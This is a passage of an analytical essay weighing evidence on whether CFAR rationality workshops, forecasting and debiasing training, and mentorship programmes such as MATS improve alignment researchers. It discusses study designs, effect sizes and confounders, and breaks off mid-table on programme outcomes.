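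Before the workshop, 34% of those asked got it right, and afterwards 43% of a different group did. With about 60 people in each group, these figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26. CFAR would have needed about 450 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 34% to 43%. (The smaller change in emotional stability was significant because Keys could compare the same people's answers before and after.)

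Salamon hoped to improve thinking in groups as well as individually, so conversation might have been a better place to look for improvement. Keys asked whether people had talked in the past week about a bias in their own thinking, whether a friend had recently pointed out something they could improve, and how often they had discussed strategies for becoming more effective. Taken together, the answers did not change. The share who had talked about a bias in their own thinking rose slightly, from 56% to 64%, which could easily be chance.

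In 2012 CFAR tried a more direct measure, interviewing people about intellectual topics before the workshop and rating how well they reasoned. The ratings proved unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR never repeated the interviews after the workshop and dropped them from later studies. As a result, the studies provide almost no evidence about the kind of reasoning that researchers do.

### Other explanations for the gains

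Keys discusses four ways in which people's answers could have improved without the workshop doing them any good.

Nearly all the measures were self-reported, and the better answer was usually obvious, so participants may have flattered themselves. Keys replies that the same people took both surveys, so any such bias should largely cancel out. It might even have been stronger in the first survey, since participants were about to meet the people running the workshop. He adds that some of the scales have a good record. For example, people's scores on the happiness scale agree to some extent with what their friends say.

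This is a reasonable defence of the standard scales, but it doesn't apply to the two largest gains. As Keys admits, the workshop probably taught people that they ought to plan for obstacles and that their emotions ought to help them. A participant who had learned only what a good answer looks like would score higher on both. Answers to some questions about more concrete facts, such as income, hours worked, or how many people would offer them a place to stay, did not improve significantly. The share of people in a romantic relationship did rise significantly, from 58% to 67%.

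Keys notes that a control group that stayed at home would not solve this problem, because only attendees would have learned the approved answers. As a better remedy, CFAR asked two friends of each participant to describe the participant before the workshop and again about a year later. Friends can be biased too, especially if they have heard a lot about the workshop, but they did not attend the classes. Keys was about to analyse the friends' answers when he published his report. CFAR does not seem to have published those answers, or the ones it collected from friends in the 2012 trial.

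The 61 people who never returned the second survey may have gained less than those who did. If they gained nothing on average, the true effects are 69% as large as the measured ones. An effect of 0.45 becomes 0.31, and the effect on conscientiousness falls from 0.24 to 0.17. Keys thought this too pessimistic, though he noted that some of the missing people may have got worse.

He checked in two ways whether dropouts had inflated the gain. On an overall score that combined 12 measures, the average change was 0.54 of the standard deviation of people's changes, which would mean that roughly 70% of respondents improved overall. The first tenth to reply had gained much more (1.29), but among everyone else the gain hardly depended on how quickly they replied. Extending that pattern to the people who never replied gave an average of 0.51. CFAR also followed up with the missing people from the last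 two workshops until 42 of 48 had answered, and the average there was again 0.54. Those two workshops might have been better than the earlier ones, which would hide some of the inflation. Still, dropouts probably don't explain much of the gain.

People in their twenties might improve over a year just by growing older. Keys cites studies finding that happiness, emotional stability and extraversion do not rise on average over that decade, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year, compared with the 0.24 he found.

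But those are averages for the general population, and people who sign up for a course in changing their habits are presumably trying to change in other ways too. A reader made this point in the discussion of *My experience of the 2025 CFAR workshop*, after someone compared the gain in work satisfaction favourably with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3. The antidepressant figure excludes the improvement that patients also show on a placebo, whereas CFAR's 0.36 includes the effects of everything that happened to people that year. The person who made the comparison agreed that it was flawed.

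Keys has a better argument. For practical reasons, the time between the two surveys varied from about six months to a year and a half. If people had been steadily improving on their own, those who waited longest should have improved most, but waiting time and improvement were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

His figures allow a rough check of this argument. If steady growth explained the whole gain, the correlation should have been about 0.16, but with 135 people the data are compatible with correlations between about −0.22 and 0.12. So steady growth probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but it could explain half of it. The test also doesn't rule out a burst of change. Someone who decides in January to sort her life out may book a workshop, change jobs and start seeing a therapist by June, then change little for the rest of the year.

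Even an imperfect comparison group, without random admission, would have given some idea of how much people interested in self-improvement change in a year. One commenter suggested using people who wanted to attend but couldn't make the dates. CFAR had considered comparison groups but thought there would be too few such people. It had also considered recruiting LessWrong readers, newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants, but decided against it for this study.

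People may sign up for a workshop when life is going unusually badly, and then recover. This is regression to the mean, and it is why a group of depressed patients will usually look better a few months later whether or not the treatment works. The doctoral student, for instance, might apply to CFAR in the month when she feels most trapped. A year later she would probably feel less stuck even if the workshop had been cancelled.

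Keys replies that many people signed up months in advance, which gave them time to recover before the first survey. That helps, but some low points, such as being stuck in a doctorate, can last for years. He also asked CFAR's staff whether participants tended to arrive at a low point or a high one, on a scale from −10 to 10. The five who answered gave +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2. The average is slightly on the high side, which would mean that the study understates the gains, but five guesses that differ in sign can't establish that, and all five people stressed how unsure they were. CFAR could have tested it by surveying people when they signed up and again a week before the workshop, to see whether they improved while they waited.

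This objection most weakens the results on feeling stuck and satisfaction with work, since people are likely to attend a workshop when they feel stuck or dissatisfied. It matters less for conscientiousness, which does not usually change much from month to month. The gains in emotional stability and self-efficacy have the best support because they also appeared in the 2012 trial, where random admission helped rule out both natural growth and recovery from a bad month. But those gains were small in 2015, and both studies relied on self-report.

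Even if the workshop caused every gain in the study, the gains would mostly support the claim that the training equips people. Someone who plans better and finishes more projects will probably get more research done. But the participants were not a sample of alignment researchers, and nobody examined their research.

### The dispute over measures

CFAR's 2017 report on its alumni used CFAR's own measure, the IEI, and left out the personality scales. A LessWrong user found this strange in *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* The IEI depends on people's accounts of how a workshop changed their lives, and nobody else uses it, so its results can't be compared with those of other courses. The user wanted CFAR to give every group of participants a standard personality test before and after the workshop, along with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which people complete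 visual patterns.

Keys pointed the critic to the 2015 study, which had used a standard personality test and found the changes the critic was hoping for. Keys said CFAR was still collecting such data but had left them out of the 2017 report. That report was about alumni's impact on the world, and a small average rise in conscientiousness seemed less relevant to their impact.

The critic's choice of Raven's matrices was weaker. Another reader objected that almost every attempt to raise the kind of intelligence they measure through training has failed, and that CFAR wasn't trying to raise it. Keys added that a person could become brilliant at solving practical problems without scoring any higher on the matrices. One advantage of the matrices is that people can't improve their scores by describing themselves more favourably.

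Keys regarded standard scales as a check that the workshop was doing something. He gave four reasons why they had not helped CFAR improve it:

- The results arrived months later.
- They were too noisy to distinguish one workshop from the next.
- They were only loosely related to what CFAR wanted to achieve.
- They measured the workshop as a whole, so nobody could tell whether a new version of the trigger-action planning class, say, was better than the old one.

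His own study supports the point about noise. It had about 15 respondents per workshop, so CFAR could reliably have detected a difference between two workshops' effects on conscientiousness only if one raised it by about 0.6 standard deviations more than the other, which is over twice the average gain.

These are good reasons for an instructor not to redesign a class around a personality test. They apply less to a donor, or a researcher deciding whether to give up a week, who wants to know whether the whole workshop is worth it and can wait a year to find out. One reader suspected that if CFAR found large personality changes, it would say they weren't what it was trying to measure. The reader accepted that a group doing early research might have to develop its measures as it went along, but thought outsiders should then demand much more evidence before believing it was making progress. That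 seems right. An organisation can reasonably say that no existing test measures what it teaches, but it then has to devise a better one or accept that others will doubt its results.

In the same discussion, Keys said he was analysing a couple of years of further data. CFAR doesn't seem to have published the analysis. With several hundred more participants, it might at least have shown whether people solved the puzzle about Jack and Anne more often after a workshop.

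CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* says that CFAR held its first mainline workshop since 2022 that month, that it went "quite well", and that another was planned near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. CFAR has made small changes to many of its classes and added new material, but says that the core is intact and that CFAR will "continue to bet" on participants gaining the same skills as earlier participants did.

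## Does training in calibration, debiasing and disagreement work elsewhere?

CFAR's own studies could not show whether its workshops improved anyone's reasoning. Psychologists and management researchers have tested similar lessons on larger groups, including volunteer forecasters, business students and people starting companies. None of their trials was about alignment research, so the results matter here only if the skills carry over to that work.

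### An hour of lessons for forecasters

In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Partly in response, the intelligence community created a research division, IARPA, which ran a four-year tournament in forecasting political and economic events. One of the five university-based teams that competed, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to test whether people can learn to forecast better.

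*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a forecasting experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to a training module or a control group. The module took less than an hour and taught people to start from a comparison class, which means asking how often similar events have happened before. It also covered averaging independent estimates, adjusting a forecast in proportion to new evidence, and common biases. Each year the volunteers received 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They chose which to answer and could change their probabilities until the outcome was known.

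| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Controls | Improvement in Brier score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% | 0.6 |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% | 0.3 |

The effect sizes come from the differences between the groups' average scores. (For the last year, the article's text gives the controls the better average. This is apparently a misprint, since Chang and colleagues report a significant gain from training.)

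These gains are small in absolute terms. The tournament used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for "it happens" and "it doesn't" and runs from 0 to 2. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.18. A 10% improvement lowers that to 0.162, which is the score for saying 71.5%. But most forecasters had similar scores, so in the first year the same gain put the average trained forecaster ahead of about two thirds of the controls. A researcher choosing between two projects would rarely change her mind because a probability moved by a point or two, though the improvement might help her a little over hundreds of decisions.

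The trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament, roughly nine months later. Their scores depended on real events, so unlike CFAR's participants, they could not improve their results by describing themselves more favourably.

The controls received no lesson, however, so part of the gain may have come from extra motivation or attention. In the first year, another 113 people took a quite different module, based on the sort of training intelligence analysts already received. They learned to question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases. They improved by 11%, about as much as those who had learned about probability. Perhaps both modules contained something useful, or perhaps any hour spent thinking about how to forecast helps.

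In the last year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Their forecasts were more accurate when they said they had used comparison classes, while the module's advice on political reasoning made no clear difference. This is only a correlation, because the forecasters chose when to use each principle. The result for comparison classes fits the story of Kahneman's curriculum team. Keys measured four planning habits, and asking how similar projects had gone was the only one that did not significantly increase after a CFAR workshop.

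Forecasters who practised by returning to the same questions and updating their answers tended to be more accurate, but having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference. Training may have worked partly by getting people to update more often, though the evidence for this was clear only in the first year.

The tournament gives little reason to think that alignment researchers are too able to gain much from such a simple lesson. Forecasters who scored higher on tests of reasoning and numeracy were more accurate, but after the first year there was no significant sign that training helped them less than it helped others. About two thirds of the volunteers in the last two years had some graduate education.

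The results also give Critch's calibration game some indirect support. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post about Open Philanthropy's practice, calls the study "especially compelling". It separately says that Open Philanthropy was working with developers on a more extensive calibration game for its staff.

A researcher could use the same methods to predict whether an experiment will work by Friday, but it is less clear that they would help her predict whether a safety technique will still work on much more capable systems. The tournament's questions had definite answers within months, and the events often had obvious precedents. A question about a new kind of AI system may have several possible comparison classes that give very different answers, and choosing among them requires knowledge of the field.

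Skill in political forecasting may not carry over to AI either. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), the tournament's best forecasters were open-minded and good at spotting patterns, which should help them with any subject. But they also understood geopolitics better than others and followed current affairs constantly. Expertise alone isn't enough, though. In earlier research by Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than those who claimed to be experts in it. Those experts had mostly lacked quick, clear feedback and training in probability.

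### Discussion in teams

The tournament also gives some support to Salamon's hope of improving how groups think. Mellers and colleagues (2014) analysed its first two years and found that working in teams, training, and putting the most accurate forecasters together each improved both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The teams shared information and discussed the reasons for their forecasts. This is somewhat like double crux, but team members did not need to disagree, and nobody taught them to look for a belief that would change both people's minds. CFAR's 2021 handbook acknowledged that nobody had formally studied double crux. Soares had the impression that it had helped MIRI's researchers work together. The result for teams suggests a simpler explanation for this, that the researchers spent more time explaining their reasons to each other.

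Forecasting teams could look things up and share what they found, but two people who only search their existing beliefs may find their crux and still not know who is right. This difference is relevant to the complaint from the reader who had practised double crux on a question that nobody present knew anything about.

A fair test of double crux would not be hard to design. Researchers could find pairs of people who disagree about something that will be settled within a few months, such as whether a model will reach a certain score on a benchmark. They would teach double crux to half the pairs, chosen at random, and ask the rest to talk for the same length of time. If double crux works, the pairs who used it should make more accurate forecasts. More agreement would not be enough, because two people can agree on a wrong answer.

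### A decision about a race

The forecasters knew that someone was scoring their judgement, but a researcher reading her own results has no such reminder. Kahneman doubted that training would help much then, since people may learn to correct a bias when prompted but forget to do so at work. Earlier studies gave him some reason for doubt. Short lessons improved people's reasoning on problems like the ones they had practised, but the improvement often did not carry over to new problems unless the training was extensive, as in a statistics course, or people knew they were being tested.

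Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to test people without their knowledge. Their subjects were 290 graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, which offered free training in managerial decision-making.

The training was a detective video game that took 80 to 100 minutes. Players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that often brought out confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. After each level, the game explained the bias, pointed out where players had shown it, and gave them practice problems with immediate feedback.

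In one type of problem, a baker replaced the usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake still turned out well. Players learned to test whether the honey was responsible by baking the cake again with sugar while keeping the other two substitutes. Researchers use the same method when they remove one component of a system to see whether the system still works.

The students also solved a business case in one of their ordinary classes, where nobody mentioned the game. In the case, which is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, each student played the head of a motor-racing team and had to choose between racing and withdrawing. Withdrawing would certainly cost money, and the likely rewards made racing attractive unless the engine was going to fail. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures, with no obvious pattern. A second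 graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races in which the engine had survived. Students had to compare the two graphs to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of students who had not yet played the game chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. Racing was the wrong choice, so most of the trained students still chose wrongly. The relative reduction is 19%, as the abstract on the journal's website states. The article as first published gave 29%, which doesn't match its own percentages.

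Students picked their own training sessions, so this was not a randomised trial. They counted as trained if their session came before the case, and more diligent students might have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained group scored somewhat higher on a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, either because of the training or because they were more reflective to begin with.

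Sellier and colleagues therefore looked at students who played the game within a few days of the case, since those who played just before it should closely resemble those who played just after. If selection explained the result, the gap should have been smaller among these students, but it was larger.

| Students included | Number | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% |
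| Played within 3 days of the case | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Played within 2 days | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Played within 1 day | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

This makes selection a less likely explanation, but the groups are small and overlap, and Sellier and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

How long the effect lasted is less clear. Of the students who had trained at most 11 days before the case, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had trained about six or seven weeks before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but the second group's rate is only nine percentage points below the untrained students' rate, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few people. However, *Debiasing Through Observational Learning*, a later paper, cites studies in which improvements lasted as long as three months.

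In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07). They gave slightly more arguments against it (1.23 compared with 1.08), but that difference could be due to chance. The game seems to have made students less eager to defend the attractive answer, without clearly making them better at finding what was wrong with it. Researchers need that second skill when, for example, they have to come up with other explanations for why a model's flattery score fell.

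The correct answer was also the cautious one, so the game may only have made students less willing to gamble. Trained students did feel less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not account for the result, but this does not rule out greater caution, because a student who dislikes risk can be confident that withdrawing is right. A better test would add a second case where the evidence favours the bold choice and people's prior beliefs favour the safe one. Students who had only become more cautious would do worse on it.

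Researchers who only become more cautious might publish fewer false results, but they would also give up on some good ideas. John Maxwell feared the latter when Salamon announced CFAR's new focus.

In *Rewiring decision-making*, Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) acknowledge that their result goes against most evidence since 1972, which has supported the view that people cannot improve at making decisions.

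### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Students in the racing case had all the evidence they needed, but researchers have to decide what evidence to collect and when to give up on an idea they have worked on for a year. Entrepreneurs face similar decisions, so they are a better comparison for the claim that training leads people to choose better problems.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials with 759 firms, most of them young. Founders in the treatment and control groups took business courses with the same number of sessions and the same instructors. Both groups learned the same tools, such as interviews, surveys and experiments, and received feedback. The only intended difference was that the treatment group learned to use the tools scientifically. They had to explain why their business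 should work, derive predictions that could turn out false, and test them.

For example, one founder in London who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers don't understand technical details and only want their problem solved. He predicted that products would sell better if he advertised them as solutions, and tested this by selling some memory cards as the right card for a particular device. Those cards sold much better than the others, and memory cards came to make up a third of his business.

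The control group in these trials also took a good course, so any difference between the groups should come from training in the scientific method rather than from the attention, encouragement or company of other founders that a course provides. This avoids a weakness of the forecasting experiment, and none of CFAR's studies allows the same comparison.

Research assistants then interviewed the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in the Italian trials and nine in London. They recorded whether the founders had abandoned their project, how much revenue it had earned, and how often they had made a "radical pivot", meaning a major change to what the firm offered or to its intended customers.

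| Trial | Firms | Change in chance of quitting (percentage points) | Change in number of radical pivots | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (p = 0.65) | +0.26 (p = 0.02) | +€10,799 (p = 0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (p = 0.04) | +0.01 (p = 0.86) | +€1,517 (p = 0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (p = 0.08) | −0.47 (p = 0.19) | +€3,254 (p = 0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (p = 0.04) | −0.04 (p = 0.59) | +€12,228 (p = 0.16) |
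| All four | 759 | +9.8 (p = 0.001) | −0.05 (p = 0.49) | +€6,999 (p = 0.03) |

The effect on quitting is the most convincing. It went in the same direction every time, and the scientifically trained founders also quit about 2.7 weeks sooner on average. Overall, about a third of the firms abandoned their project.

The findings on pivots are a reason to be cautious about small trials. The 2016 trial, which Camuffo and colleagues published on its own in 2020, found that scientific founders pivoted more, but none of the later trials confirmed this. An earlier version of the combined paper, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, concluded that they pivoted less. The published version found that training raised the chance of pivoting exactly once by 8.3 percentage points and lowered the chance of pivoting more than twice by 3.7 points.

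This makes sense if scientific founders change direction for good reasons and then stick to the new plan. But Camuffo and colleagues developed that explanation after seeing the data, so other researchers would need to test it on new firms. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a register of attempts to repeat published studies, does not yet list one for Camuffo and colleagues' 2024 study.

The revenue difference is less reliable than its p-value suggests. One firm earned €1.49 million, while the average was under €16,000. If that firm was in the treatment group, it alone raised the group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the difference between the groups.

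Camuffo and colleagues regard more quitting as a good outcome, because founders who drop a bad idea can put their time into something better. Their own model, in which a founder considers one idea at a time, shows why this claim needs more evidence. The founder estimates that her current idea has a chance $p_i$ of succeeding and expects her next idea to have a chance $\hat{p}_{i+1}$. The lowest chance she will accept is $\tilde{p}$.

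- If $p_i > \tilde{p}$, she commits to the current idea.
- If $p_i < \tilde{p}$ but $\hat{p}_{i+1} > \tilde{p}$, she pivots to the next one.
- If both are below $\tilde{p}$, she quits.

Scientific training could affect whether an entrepreneur pivots or quits in two ways. It could help her search efficiently, so that her next idea is more promising and she has more reason to pivot. It could also teach her what Camuffo and colleagues call methodic doubt, so that she thinks of more ways an idea could fail, demands better evidence and is more likely to quit. Since training increased quitting, they infer that doubt had the stronger effect.

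A founder who requires at least a 30% chance of success will pivot if she gives her current idea 25% and her next one 35%. If a course persuades her to require 40%, she will quit instead, even though she is no better at judging ideas than before. So more quitting is an improvement only if founders mostly drop bad ideas, and nobody can observe what an abandoned company would have earned.

Alignment researchers have the same difficulty when they drop a research agenda. They also get less feedback than founders, who can offer a product to customers and see whether they buy it. Researchers probably have less to learn from this kind of course. In the three later trials, only 36% of founders had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, whereas someone with a doctorate in machine learning has already spent years testing hypotheses. She may still not have used that experience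 to judge whether her own agenda is worth another year.

Even for founders, the course changed behaviour only modestly. The research assistants rated how scientifically each founder made decisions, from 0 to 5. The treatment group scored 0.32 points higher, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Why skills seldom carry over

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a skill to a different kind of problem. Near transfer is between similar tasks, and far transfer is between tasks that have little or nothing in common. For CFAR's defenders to be right, the training must transfer from exercises about tattoos, emails and careers to AI research.

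A theory from 1901 predicts that transfer will be difficult. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that learning carries over to the extent that two tasks share common elements. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues give an example in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. Learning analytic geometry should help a student with calculus because the subjects overlap, but learning Latin sentence structure should not.

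Sala and colleagues tested the prediction by combining existing meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 participants. Much of the research was on working-memory training, in which people practise holding information in mind and manipulating it. The table shows the average effect in standard deviations. An "active" control group did another demanding activity, so that both groups had reason to expect an improvement.

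| Studies included | Other memory tasks (near transfer) | Reasoning, language and similar tasks (far transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for unpublished results | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only those with active controls | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Only those with active controls, corrected for unpublished results | 0.19 | 0.01 |

People who practised memory tasks got better at other memory tasks, but not at reasoning. Video games, music lessons, chess and games that combine mental and physical exercise were no better at improving unrelated abilities. Music lessons appeared to improve children's other abilities by 0.19 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.03 when Sala and colleagues included only studies with active controls. They conclude that failure to generalise is a constant feature of human cognition.

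Part of the far-transfer effect in the first row was evidently a placebo effect. CFAR's before-and-after study had no control group, so its results could partly reflect a placebo effect too.

But CFAR had a different aim from these programmes. *Cognitive Training*, a later paper on the same subject, defines cognitive training as demanding tasks or activities meant to raise general cognitive ability. CFAR taught people methods and when to use each one. A person who learns to ask how long similar projects took can ask that about a kitchen renovation or a paper on interpretability, even though she has not become more intelligent.

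The closest precedent for CFAR in this literature may be teaching children the programming language LOGO. Teachers hoped it would improve the children's reasoning in general. Sala (2017) lists it as a case of failed far transfer. Along with the skill, the children had learned a way of thinking, but they apparently didn't use it outside programming.

Sellier's students, by contrast, seem to have applied a lesson about cakes to a decision about engines. The tasks look very different, but both reward looking for evidence against one's first idea. Whether this is near or far transfer depends on which elements one counts, and the theory doesn't specify those in advance. If people decide that two tasks have something in common only after seeing training transfer between them, the theory doesn't explain the transfer.

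Sellier and colleagues suggest that transfer may be easier when people learn a general rule and then practise it on several kinds of problem, as they did with three kinds in the study's game. By that standard, CFAR taught well when it had participants apply every technique to their own bugs. But the bugs were mostly personal, so the techniques would transfer most easily to other personal problems, including whether to leave a doctorate.

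For a technique to transfer to research, people would need to practice it on research. A mathematician who used comparison classes on ten of her own conjectures, then checked how they turned out, would rely little on transfer. But she would be learning something close to what a good supervisor teaches.

### CFAR's classes in the light of these trials

Of the three, calibration practice has the best evidence. The forecasting trials were randomised, scored people's forecasts against real events and found a benefit in all four years. They support using probabilities and comparison classes on questions that will be answered within months. But CFAR's 2021 handbook has no class devoted to calibration, so later participants may have had less of this training.

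Trigger-action plans already had good evidence behind them, and the newer trials add nothing to it.

Goal factoring, like the founders' course, makes people state what a plan is meant to achieve and consider dropping it. But the founders also had to predict something and go out and test it, while goal factoring relies mostly on imagination. The doctoral student who presses an imaginary button learns about her own motives but not whether an alignment group would hire her. None of these trials tested anything like Focusing, or the internal form of double crux that Garrabrant used when he was stuck.

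When MIRI researchers credited a technique with changing their careers or getting them past an obstacle in their work, they usually named goal factoring, Focusing or internal double crux. The trials neither support nor refute these claims. They support a much less personal kind of training, which alumni hardly mentioned.

Based on these trials, an organisation could train alignment researchers by teaching them about comparison classes for an hour and then having them record predictions about their own experiments for several months, preferably in teams. This was hard in 2016, when a researcher might have finished only a few projects in that time. Now that AI agents can return results within hours, she could make and score dozens of predictions a week about the problems she works on.

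## Do technical training and mentorship matter more?

The rival view is that alignment research is a craft people learn by doing research under someone who is already good at it. Someone who holds this view would send the doctoral student to a good supervisor instead of a workshop. They would say that a beginner first needs enough programming and mathematics to be useful, and that a summer on one real project would then teach her more about research than any number of classes on thinking. She would also have a paper to show employers.

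CFAR's success stories are compatible with this. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which included both rationality classes and several days of research alongside MIRI's staff.

### What employers ask for

MATS, the mentoring programme, has twice asked people in the field what talent they are short of. In early 2024 it interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, for half an hour to two hours each. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) sorts the people they wanted into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and are good at choosing the next one. "Connectors" come up with new ideas that link theory to experiment. "Amplifiers" know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

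Nearly every interviewee wanted Iterators, and many asked for something like 50 more of them, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Connectors are probably closest to the independent thinkers Salamon hoped to help, and few organisations were looking for one. One interviewee said there were already a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

A few interviewees thought a test of general intelligence could identify a promising Connector, but most put more trust in weeks of conversation with several experts. *Talent Needs* concludes that by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it. The research on transfer would lead us to expect this.

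In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed another 23 people for MATS and found a different shortage. Plenty of talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and judged candidates mainly by whether they had worked with someone the organisation trusted. Credentials, interviews and even publications counted for less, and an ordinary academic reference counted for almost nothing, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

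Employers did ask for technical skills, such as navigating a large codebase. But Teichman calls research taste perhaps the "most essential and elusive" skill. It is the ability to pick promising directions, keep projects to a sensible size, and set priorities without constant guidance. Salamon wanted to improve much the same ability, so she and the employers mostly agree on what researchers need but disagree about how people acquire it.

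No one in either set of interviews asked for training in calibration or debiasing. The closest request was a suggestion in 2025 that researchers should learn about forecasting and the assumptions behind different research agendas.

Most of the technical organisations in the 2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI agents take over more of the routine experiments. Teichman also heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code that somebody later has to rewrite. If this is right, technical experience still matters when agents write the code, because experienced engineers notice what is wrong with it.

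These are impressions from 54 interviews, and MATS has an interest in the result because it runs a mentoring programme and found a shortage of mentors. It also interviewed existing organisations, which one reader of the 2024 interviews thought was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Organisations with an agenda need people to carry it out, and they would give the same answer even if the agenda were mistaken.

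### How people learn research taste

In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda (2025) argues that taste is mostly learned. Nanda works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and often mentors beginners. He uses "taste" for the judgement calls in a project that have no obvious right answer, such as which odd result to follow up or whether an experiment will be convincing. Taste is partly gut feeling, but it also includes knowledge of the field, a sense of which problems matter, and enough conviction to get through setbacks.

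He compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many examples. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was well designed. But it can take months to learn whether the idea behind it was worth pursuing, so researchers get few examples to learn from for the decisions that matter most.

Suppose one researcher chooses projects that succeed 60% of the time and another chooses projects that succeed 40% of the time. After ten projects each, which could take five years, there is still about a one-in-four chance that the second researcher has had at least as many successes as the first, so neither could learn much about their own taste from their record.

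A mentor can supply examples much faster. Nanda tells beginners to predict what their mentor will say before asking a question, then work out why they were wrong. At five questions a week, a student would get about 200 corrections in a 40-week year. He also recommends paraphrasing the mentor's reasoning back to them. He thinks mentors may speed up learning more than anything else does. He also warns that taste from other fields often transfers poorly.

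But the mentor's answers are only his opinion, and if he has misjudged what matters, she will learn his mistake 200 times a year. The physicists who wrongly believed in the luminiferous aether presumably had good supervisors too. *A Model of Research Skill*, which draws on interviews with Nanda and other successful researchers, suggests that feedback is worse in research than in programming or startups. Weak feedback makes a mentor more valuable to a beginner, but it also makes it harder for the mentor to discover that he is wrong.

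### Does technical skill predict good research?

MATS has unusually good data on its applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026) analysed this round and several earlier ones, for which it also had mentors' ratings of the people they had supervised.

Many MATS applicants had taken a timed programming test called CodeSignal. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a better score than a randomly chosen rejected one between 70% and 78% of the time. Among admitted applicants, however, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings in each of three separate rounds.

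This result suggests that, above some level, better programming no longer distinguishes the better researchers. It doesn't show that programming is useless to alignment researchers, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and nearly all of them could program well. Weaker programmers might have struggled. The whole application predicted ratings somewhat better than the test did, but it still explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three rounds that MATS analysed.

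The ratings are a rough measure. Mentors scored several qualities separately, but someone who did well on one usually did well on all of them. MATS suspects a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. Some of Teichman's interviewees also found it hard to judge researchers, and said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

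In 2026, some MATS mentors also tested applicants' research taste by having them assess a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took the test.

| Grade on the taste test | People | Share that at least one mentor ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
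| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The scores were almost unrelated to MATS's overall score for technical and research skills (a correlation of 0.03), so the test seems to measure something that a CV does not show. But mentors' rankings only show whom they wanted to work with. When MATS did the analysis, nobody knew yet whether high scorers went on to do better research.

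The last row is a little alarming because the 24 people flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. Either AI systems already have decent research taste, or people can do well on this test without it.

### What became of the graduates

Four programmes provide the most useful figures. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds in 2024. BlueDot Impact looked up everyone it had accepted onto a 2022 alignment course, in which small groups read and discussed articles. AI Safety Camp puts people into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks, and its organisers commissioned Arb Research to assess it. ARENA, a five-week London course on the machine learning skills needed for safety work, surveyed participants before and after its May and June 2026 round.

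| Programme | People followed up | Outcome | Outcome credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four rounds | 72 alumni who answered a survey (46%) | 78% working on alignment, in a job or independently; 68% had published | 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise |
| BlueDot, 2022 | All 342 people accepted, through online profiles and a survey | 123 in roughly full-time safety work, up from 18 | Most of 20 people |
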